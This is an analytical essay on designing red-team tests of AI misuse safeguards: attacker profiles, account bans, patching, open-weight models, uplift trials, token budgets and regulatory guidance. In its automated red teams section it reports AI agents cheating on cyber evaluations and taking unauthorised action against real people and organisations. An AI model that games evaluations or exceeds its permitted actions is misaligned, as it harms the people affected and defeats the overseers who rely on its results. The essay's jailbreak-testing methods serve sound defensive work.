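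An attacker's budget can affect how a developer runs a safeguard. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets, so that it can patch them, whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. If it also wanted to stop the criminal group, it would have to buy much more expensive jailbreaks or accept that the group could buy them first.

### Why developers test bans and patching separately

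Clymer and colleagues leave account bans out of the main red-team test because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks and produces more erratic results. A second team tries to get past the identity checks to estimate how long each ban would delay an attacker. This team can't use illegal methods, so experts have to estimate their effect. The developer needs to redo these estimates only when the identity checks change.

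Suppose a tester spends 40 hours getting 20 requests answered and would have been banned six times. If the second team needs 15 hours to open each new account, the evasion cost is

40 + 6 × 15 = 130 hours.

If real attackers can buy an account in one hour, they need only 46 hours to evade the safeguards. The main test would give the same result either way, so a developer that tested everything except the bans could overestimate the time needed almost threefold.

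Patching needs separate treatment because testers use jailbreaks faster than a novice would. In the example, the developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block new jailbreaks. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could get every request on the list answered before the patch arrives, while a novice working in a laboratory might need only three answers a day. Clymer and colleagues correct for this by applying the patch after a tester gets three answers or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

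This correction would be a mistake in a test that represents the criminal group. Automated agents can use hundreds of answers in a day, so patching after three answers would make the safeguard look far more effective than it is.

Testers may also find too few jailbreaks to show how well patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak a tester finds and giving them to different testers. The developer can then judge patching by how it would have worked in several versions of the same event, rather than by one or two lucky discoveries.

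Testing safeguards separately can miss how they affect each other. Testers who risk no ban have little reason to be careful, so Clymer and colleagues penalise them for behaviour that would have led to a ban. Careful attackers also set off fewer alarms, which gives the developer fewer examples to use in its next patch.

### Which safeguard to test first

A developer should first test the safeguard whose failure is plausible and would change its decision. In an invented example, a developer won't release a model if it expects more than 0.20 harmful successes a year, and it expects 0.17 if every safeguard works as intended. It recalculates the estimate with one safeguard failing at a time to see which failures would raise it above 0.20.

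| What fails | Expected successes a year | Increase | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17 | | Yes |
| One classifier | 0.195 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Account bans | 0.36 | 0.19 | No |

The developer should test the bans first, unless they are far less likely to fail than the classifier. Failed bans would add 7.6 times as much risk as a failed classifier (0.19 ÷ 0.025), so if the developer ranks safeguards by probability of failure times added risk, the classifier comes first only if it is more than 7.6 times as likely to fail. This ranking gives the classifier somewhat too much priority, because its failure alone wouldn't stop the release.

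Doubts about the bans can rule out a release before anyone tests them. If there is a 16% chance that they fail, the expected number of successes is about

0.17 + 0.16 × 0.19 = 0.20.

At any higher probability, the developer is over its limit and needs either evidence that the bans work or stronger safeguards elsewhere. Doubts about the classifier alone could not put the developer over its limit, since the estimate would be only 0.195 even if the classifier were certain to fail.

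The calculation can mislead if the developer considers only one failure at a time. Suppose refusal training and the classifier each catch most of what the other misses, so that either failure alone leaves the estimate below 0.20 but both together raise it to 0.30. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But the same jailbreak may work on both. If one fails in half of the cases where the other does, both fail 5% of the time. In its advice to the US standards agency, NIST, the think tank IAPS (2024) raised the problem of common causes that can overcome several layers of defence at once. A developer that relies on overlapping safeguards should therefore test them together as well as separately.

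The attacker model determines most of the numbers in this calculation. Bans matter so much in the example because the developer expects attackers like the graduate researcher, who would struggle to return after being banned. If the developer expected only criminals with a supply of accounts, it should already have assumed that bans would do little to stop them. Its estimate would then be higher but would hardly change if the bans failed, so it would test another safeguard first.

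The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, similarly commits developers who sign it to test safeguards in proportion to how much their decision depends on them. That is sensible, but a developer needs a calculation like the one above to know how much depends on a safeguard.

### Testing again when the attackers change

More people look for jailbreaks after a release, and they may publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend continuous testing, in which the red team can search the internet for jailbreaks, as users would.

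A change in the attackers doesn't always require a new test. If there are just more attackers of the kind the developer expected, the developer can rerun the calculation with the old test results. In the example, 18% more attempts would raise the estimate from 0.17 to just over 0.20, and the developer would have to act even though its safeguards worked as well as before. But the old results may not apply to a new kind of attacker. Tests with people typing questions, for instance, reveal little about attackers who run automated agents.

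The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to update their threat models as they learn how attackers behave, and to consider linking each threat to particular tests. The rise in medium-risk accounts in Anthropic's study gave the company reason to do both. A developer can decide to test again without first determining how much of such a rise comes from better detection.

Guru and colleagues also found that some signs of misuse are poor indicators of how dangerous an attacker is. Requests for help with phishing were about as common among the highest-risk accounts as among the lowest-risk ones, but several techniques for working inside a victim's network were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts. A detector could therefore do very well on a test full of phishing requests and still miss the people who most concern the company.

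Anthropic accordingly extended its classifiers to cover the techniques associated with high risk, along with its probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. It is also working on ways to detect agents that choose their next target without human direction. It now immediately blocks some requests to its most capable models, including those for ransomware or mass data theft. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program to continue work that attackers might also do.

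These changes fit the evidence, but Guru and colleagues don't report how many attackers the new safeguards catch or how many legitimate users they block. The study also can't show whether the safeguards would work on attackers whom Anthropic never detected. To find out, the company would have to test the safeguards on simulated attacks that don't resemble those from accounts it has already banned.

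### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's parameters can test few of the safeguards in the table. Users can remove the classifiers, and the developer can no longer ban users, monitor their sessions or make them install a patch. Refusals remain, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that further training can remove them.

Clymer and colleagues distinguish safeguards that block access to a dangerous ability from those that keep the model from having it. Only the second kind offers much protection after an open-weight release. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make a trained model forget it (*unlearning*). Clymer and colleagues consider current unlearning methods fragile. They are unsure how well filtering works, because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses.

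The most important thing to test in an open-weight model is how much time, money and skill an attacker would need to restore the missing ability. The developer should choose testers who are more skilled than the average attacker, because one skilled person can publish the altered model for everyone else.

Timing matters more as well, because the developer can't withdraw the model if a later test reveals a problem. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, suggests offering a model through the company's own service before releasing the parameters. The developer could then see how people misuse the model while there is still time to respond. But this trial wouldn't include attackers who are waiting for a version they can run privately.

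### Official requirements on attackers

The EU's code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with a binding law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show this in other ways, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing the law for these models on 2 August 2026. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that its obligations would apply to about five to 15 companies.

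Signatories agree to write scenarios for each serious risk. They should consider factors such as the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". When they test what a model can do, they must draw out its abilities at least as skilfully as the attackers in their scenarios could. They must also leave a safety margin, partly because attackers may get around the safeguards.

The code is more explicit about who might steal a model than about who might misuse it. Signatories must state which attackers their security measures should keep from stealing a model, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The commitment on misuse requires safeguards to be robust enough against jailbreaks and further training, given how the company releases the model, but it doesn't separately require signatories to name attackers. A company could name its misuse attackers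 in its scenarios, but one that described them only as "malicious users" might be able to argue that it had complied.

Signatories must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold, and these should include changes in the attackers. In the earlier example, the developer could report that its case holds only if attempts rise by less than 18% and bans make attackers lose at least a certain number of hours. It would have to update its report if either condition failed. For their most capable models, signatories must normally update the report at least every six months.

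NIST recommends that developers draw up "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile covers the attackers, the tasks they must complete, the tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. Developers should consider how many attackers there may be, what motivates them, how willing they are to act and which other tools they already have. NIST also notes that one ability may need several profiles, since a criminal organisation and a state could use automated searches for software flaws in different ways. It advises developers testing safeguards to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's.

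This advice is closer to a full attacker model than anything in the EU code, but it has less force because NIST's guide is voluntary and still a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version after the consultation closed on 15 March 2025. The guide and the EU code both let developers choose the attackers, so two companies could follow the same guidance and test their safeguards against very different people.

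### The worst plausible attacker or the likeliest

IAPS urged NIST to recommend "adversary simulation", in which testers realistically imitate well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated attackers. This approach is attractive when the harm could be catastrophic. A safeguard that holds against a strong attacker will usually hold against weaker ones, and the developer doesn't have to know how common each kind is. The developer also relies less on records of banned accounts, which contain few careful attackers.

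But a test that every model fails is of little use for comparing safeguards. If models had to withstand a state's full-time specialists for a year to pass, one that stopped almost every criminal might get the same result as one that stopped nobody. The attackers who are hardest to stop may also need the model least. A state weapons programme with its own experts, for example, could gain less from AI than the graduate researcher does.

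Testing against the likeliest attacker is cheaper, and developers have more evidence about what such people do. The danger is that most of the harm may come from a few others. Suppose the estimate of 0.17 successes a year comes from 200 casual attackers, each with a 0.02% chance of success, and two persistent ones, each with a 6.5% chance:

200 × 0.0002 + 2 × 0.065 = 0.04 + 0.13 = 0.17.

The persistent attackers are 1% of the total but account for about three quarters of the expected successes. A developer that treated every attacker as casual would expect 0.04 successes a year and feel very safe, while one that treated every attacker as persistent would expect about 13 and not release the model. A developer needs results for both kinds of attacker, weighted by the number of each.

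Safeguards built for the worst attacker cause more false alarms. Anthropic's Fable model passes cybersecurity questions to a less capable model when its safeguards detect them. Mishcon de Reya found in its own tests that security professionals set off these safeguards during routine work that wouldn't help an attacker. This is one firm's experience, but it is what one would expect when attackers and defenders ask similar questions.

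A developer can roughly compare the damage a safeguard prevents with the harm to users it wrongly blocks. Suppose a stricter classifier reduces the persistent attackers' expected successes by a tenth, from 0.130 to 0.117, and wrongly blocks 20,000 more users a year. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the classifier prevents $13 million of expected damage, or $650 for each additional user it wrongly blocks. That is worthwhile if those users lose a few minutes, but not if they lose a week's work. If each success causes $100 billion of damage, the classifier prevents $65,000 of expected damage per user and is almost certainly worth using. Testing against the worst plausible attacker therefore makes more sense for biological weapons than for ordinary fraud.

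Developers can also be cautious about the tasks in a test without assuming an extreme attacker. For harms with many possible routes, such as malicious software, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with harder ones. Clymer and colleagues also let testers choose the order of requests, although a real novice would need the answers in a particular order. A more realistic version would divide the requests into project stages and score testers on the stage where they got the fewest answers, so that they couldn't succeed by getting answers to only the easy requests.

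The main test should usually be against the strongest attacker who probably exists, would gain substantially from the model and couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere. That rules out the casual user who gives up within an hour and the state programme that hardly needs AI. The developer should still run cheaper tests with ordinary users to measure false alarms. Verification schemes like Anthropic's can make strict safeguards less of a burden by letting known defenders through, but the developer must then test the verification too, since attackers may pose as defenders.

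## Finding testers who behave like the attackers

Once a developer has decided which attacker to test against, it has to find people who can stand in for that attacker. Criminals and terrorists won't volunteer, so the testers are usually security specialists, scientists or hobbyists. If they are less capable than the real attackers, the developer will overestimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards and underestimate the risk.

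### Conditions for a red team

In Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, the developer has to defend the quality of its red team. Testers must on average be more competent than the novices they represent, so the developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. Testers must also have at least the same resources as the novices, including other AI models, a cash budget and any jailbreaks on sale. If the developer plans to describe its safeguards publicly at release, the testers should get that description beforehand.

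The other two conditions concern motivation. Contractors receive a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while members of the public in a bounty programme earn money only for requests they get the model to answer. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than their peers, since bored testers stop looking for new attacks. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company or otherwise gain from the model's release, because they would then profit from failing to find attacks.

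These conditions are sensible, but higher average competence doesn't guarantee that the testers will find what the public finds. Suppose each of 20 testers has a 5% chance of discovering a universal jailbreak during the test. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

After release, 1,000 novices try, each with only a 0.5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

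Each tester is ten times as likely to succeed as a novice, yet the test misses the jailbreak about a third of the time, while the novices almost certainly find it. This is a good reason to keep testing after release and open part of the test to the public, as Clymer and colleagues recommend.

Competence is also hard to check. When Anthropic recruited testers for a new set of classifiers, it asked applicants to describe themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it invited 405 people, not all of whom took part, and most had tried to jailbreak models before. They were probably better at jailbreaking than a typical novice, though the evidence is self-reported. A job in the field is also weak evidence of competence. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who worked in red teaming or close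 to it, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

The developer must also decide how much to tell testers about the answers they are looking for. In the example, a tester submits an answer and learns at once how good it is. A real novice gets no such feedback and may lose weeks acting on a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues describe a more realistic version, in which testers are heavily penalised for a wrong submission, but it works only if testers don't already know the answers. They often will know them after several rounds of testing, or if the developer has replaced the dangerous questions with harmless ones whose answers are on the internet.

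### What the law keeps testers from doing

Unlike many attackers, red teams have to obey the law. They can't open accounts with stolen identities or run a model on a stolen key, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did. Experts have to estimate the effect of methods that testers can't use. This limitation matters little when modelling a lone novice without criminal contacts, but a great deal when modelling a criminal gang.

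Testers also have less to fear from a ban than real attackers do. A tester who would have been banned loses time in the scoring and perhaps some of the bonus, whereas a real attacker may lose months of work or be visited by the police. Inie and colleagues point out that red teaming is by definition free of malice, and that in military and security exercises the red team is on the same side as the defenders. Testers therefore have no reason to fear being reported to the authorities. Some real attackers would give up at the first warning, but a test with fearless testers can't show how many.

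The two gaps bias the result in opposite directions. Testers don't use illegal methods, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, but they also have nothing to fear, which makes the safeguards look weaker. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because the first concerns well-connected criminals with stolen accounts and the second concerns nervous amateurs who would have stopped.

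### Zhang's six design rules

Clymer and colleagues set conditions for one kind of attacker, the novice working alone. Zhang proposes a rule for each of the six attributes in an attacker profile, so a developer can derive the conditions for any attacker. The table applies the rules to Zhang's graduate researcher and criminal group. Most entries in the last two columns are inferences from the profiles.

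| Attribute | Rule | Test for the graduate researcher | Test for the criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Match the elicitation effort to the attacker's skill, and record the choice beforehand | Ordinary questions, perhaps to an open-weight model | Tools and workflows built around the model |
| Domain knowledge | Supply the subtasks that the attacker could already do | Supply the microbiology and test the planning | Supply little and test research on targets |
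| Organisation | Use several sessions, with divided roles for larger groups | One tester throughout | Five testers who share the work |
| Infrastructure | Declare which tier the test environment represents | A shared laboratory | Rented servers and commercially available attack tools |
| Money | Give the test a budget as serious as the attacker's | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Allow for warm-up | Months, or an extrapolation to months | A full week |

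Zhang would recruit people with doctorates or postdoctoral experience to play the researcher, because second-year undergraduates would fail at steps that the researcher finds easy. The rules are meant mainly for tests of what a model can do, and Zhang offers them as an untested starting point. They work fairly well for safeguard tests too, but the first rule needs a separate requirement for jailbreaking skill, which the taxonomy doesn't rate.

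Some of the rules can greatly change a result. Zhang asks, for example, whether a developer should count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts or once in 100. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the model has a 14% chance of solving the task within five attempts and a 95% chance within 100. Someone with a week and a large budget can make 100 attempts, but five may be more realistic for someone acting on impulse.

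Warm-up has a similar effect. Suppose testers work for eight hours, spend the first three learning how the system behaves, and then get two requests answered per hour. They finish with ten answers, or 1.25 per hour. A developer that applied this rate to a 56-hour week would expect the criminal group to get 70 answers. But the group also needs to warm up for only three hours, so it would get two answers per hour for the remaining 53 hours, or 106 in total.

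AISI's cyber tests provide some experience relevant to the rule on organisation. AISI forms teams that combine hacking and AI specialists, and has them probe a model without a fixed script. It found that this simulates a sophisticated attacker better than automated tests do, because those often miss the upper limit of a model's abilities. AISI hasn't published a figure for the difference.

### Two trials with novices

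Two trials from 2026 indicate how much the choice of tasks and participants matters. Both compared novices who had access to leading AI models from around mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet, but the results look very different.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial whose outcome forecasters had overestimated. Only about 6% of participants completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of novices on computer-based biology problems instead. (This is a different Zhang, working with the company Scale AI, the non-profit SecureBio and two universities.) Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it.

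In the second result, the share of correct answers rose roughly three and a half times, which is a large effect. It often appears as "four times as accurate", which is slightly too high because the 4.16 figure is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang, Knight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | 10 people without a science background and 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience |
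| Comparison | Random assignment to one group for the whole trial | The 10 alternated between AI and no AI; the 47 each had one or the other |
| Tasks | Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus by hand | Eight sets of questions, design problems and programming tasks |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers switched off | Left in place |
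| Measure of success | Completing all three core tasks | Correct answers |

The difference in tasks is the most likely explanation for the contrast. A model can answer a written question directly, but it can't do the physical work of an experiment. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The choice of models can't explain much of the contrast, because participants in both trials could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The difference in safeguards would, if anything, favour the laboratory group.

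The results also conflict less than they seem to. So few people finished the laboratory tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. For growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.6, a substantial benefit.

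The participants were novices in biology but not necessarily with AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, and some participants in the computer trial had worked on testing models or writing prompts. On Zhang's scale, they would share a low tier for knowledge but differ in technical sophistication. Even so, they often got less out of the models than was possible. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. A developer that used such testers to represent someone skilled with AI would underestimate the danger.

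One of the computer tasks suggests that Zhang's rule about supplied subtasks should be applied with care. In that task, a long virology problem, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having AI disappeared (53% with AI, 58% without). They think that supplying the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. The evidence is weak, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But if their explanation is right, supplying material that the attacker would not already have can hide most of what the model contributes.

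The participants' motivation also differed from what Clymer and colleagues require. Most people doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. They had little reason to cheat by using AI when they weren't supposed to, which is important in a comparison of this kind, but they also had little reason to keep pushing a model that refused. A red team needs to be rewarded for success, so a developer can't easily use one exercise for both the comparison and red-teaming.

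Neither trial measures how well safeguards work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues stress that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That figure comes from an automated analysis of what people wrote, and some participants may have met a refusal without mentioning it. It is also weak evidence about safeguards against explicitly harmful requests, because the tasks were dual-use questions. To isolate the effect of safeguards, a trial would need three groups, matching the three situations in the uplift model: one with the internet only, one with an unprotected model and one with the protected model.

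### How much testers spend on computation

When an AI agent does most of the work, the test's budget can matter as much as the testers. Developers usually limit the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because every token costs money. AISI and the security company Irregular raised these limits far above the usual level for *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

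AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) later expressed the effect as the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a fixed token limit understates the newest models' abilities most. One simulated network would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

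*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern, with no sign of a limit, in seven models attacking two simulated networks. But on a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

These budgets are small compared with what attackers can spend. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Even an attacker in Zhang's lowest financial tier, with under $1,000, could pay for dozens of runs. A developer that sets a lower limit to save money assumes an attacker less willing to spend than almost any on record.

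The right limit also depends on the attacker's motive. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose every attempt uses its full budget, and a limit of $1 per attempt gives a 1% success rate, $10 gives 25% and $60 gives 40%. The cost per success is then $100, $40 and $150 respectively. A criminal who can choose among many victims would do best at $10. A spy who needs to get into one particular network would pay more per success for a higher chance of getting in, so a test that represents the spy should use the $60 limit.

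AISI measured the models' capabilities, not how well safeguards would stop them. An attacker who runs an agent for five times as long also sends the developer many more requests to inspect. A larger budget could increase both the agent's chance of success and the developer's chance of noticing the attack, and a realistic safeguard test must allow for both.

### AISI's studies of people who jailbreak models

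Nobody knows precisely how much better a trained jailbreaker is than an untrained one, or a team than a person working alone. In May 2025, AISI announced "human jailbreaking studies" to investigate this by looking at people's background, training and collaboration. The posts on red-team research that AISI had published by 23 November 2026 include no results from them.

The answers would change how developers use their tests. Clymer and colleagues measure each tester separately, which suits an attacker who works alone. If five people who share their discoveries progress much faster than five people working separately, this method will overstate the effort the criminal group needs to evade the safeguards. If training matters more than background, a developer could teach ordinary recruits instead of competing for a few specialists, but it should also worry more about guides on criminal forums.

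The earlier study *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) separated two of the factors that affect jailbreaking by dividing 92 people into four groups, novices and experts with and without help from ChatGPT. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and those who answered 6 or more counted as experts. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they could put a confident beginner among the experts or a modest specialist among the novices. A timed trial on a few standard requests would sort testers better, at least for exercises that represent a specific attacker.

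Comparing past exercises is a poor substitute for a controlled study. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) groups them by type of tester (red-teaming specialists, experts in the harmful field or paid members of the public), number of testers, and whether the testers worked alone or in teams. But the exercises also used different models, requests and rewards, any of which could cause a difference in results.

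### Automated red teams

Software can attack a model thousands of times, and its operators can repeat the same test after every change to the safeguards. Automated attacks have also become much stronger, so they are no longer just a cheap first check. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Automated attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had stopped all but a few per cent of automated attacks. Part of the gap arose because the people could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks were limited to a single message. Those defences and attacks are now old, but it is still risky to test a defence only against the kind of attack it was built for. More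 recently, Timm and colleagues found that random automated search and expert-built attacks succeeded in largely the same areas of misuse on the two most vulnerable models, although the experts succeeded more often. This suggests that automated search can find weak areas even when its success rate understates how weak they are.

Software imitates some attackers better than others. It doesn't get tired, risk losing a job or consider going back to textbooks, so it can't show how long different novices would keep trying before giving up. But for a group like GTG-1002, which had an AI agent carry out most of an operation, an automated red team is a closer imitation than human testers typing prompts. The developer should then give the agent tools similar to the group's and a human operator who intervenes about as often as the group's did.

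AI testers bring their own problems. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a developer has to check that an agent really solved a task before counting it as a success. AISI has also disclosed an incident in which agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An automated red team therefore needs a closed environment, which makes it less like an attacker on the open internet.

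### Checking the attacker model against later incidents

After release, a developer can compare its assumptions with what attackers actually do, but counting successful attacks takes far too long when the concern is rare catastrophes. The developer in the earlier example expected 0.17 harmful successes a year. If that estimate is right, the chance of a year without any is e^(−0.17), or 84%. If the true figure is five times as high, the chance is e^(−0.85), or 43%. A year without harmful successes is therefore only about twice as likely if the estimate is right as if it is five times too low. Three such years in a row would be nearly eight times as likely, but by then the AI model would probably be obsolete.

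More common events are more useful to predict. Before release, the developer can write down how many misuse attempts it expects to detect, how they will divide among attacker profiles, how long the public will take to find a universal jailbreak, and how soon banned users will return. It should also decide how large an error would lead it to revise its model of the attackers. Adding incidents to Zhang's proposed public register of attacker profiles would reveal attackers that nobody had tested against.

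A count of detected attempts is hard to interpret without knowing how many the developer missed. One way to estimate this is to have testers misuse the released service without telling the people who monitor it. Suppose the monitoring team catches 20 of 50 testers, or 40%, and also catches 160 real attackers. If real attackers are equally easy to catch, there were about 400 in total. If they are more careful and the team catches only 20% of them, there were about 800. The quality of the testers matters here as much as it did before release, because careless testers are easier to catch and would make the monitoring look more effective and the attackers look fewer than they are.

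Controlled trials can also correct an attacker model before any harm occurs. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 19% of novices without AI and 40% of those with it would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, although growing cells was easier than expected. An uplift model based on the planning figures would have overestimated both what novices could do alone and how much AI helped.

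Individual incidents are most useful for finding attackers whom the threat model left out. After each serious case, the developer can rate the attacker on the attributes it used for its tests and compare the two. If they differ only in money or time, the developer may just need to change the numbers in its calculation. But it needs different testers if the attacker worked in a way that no tester did. GTG-1002 would have been such an attacker for a developer that had tested only with people typing questions.
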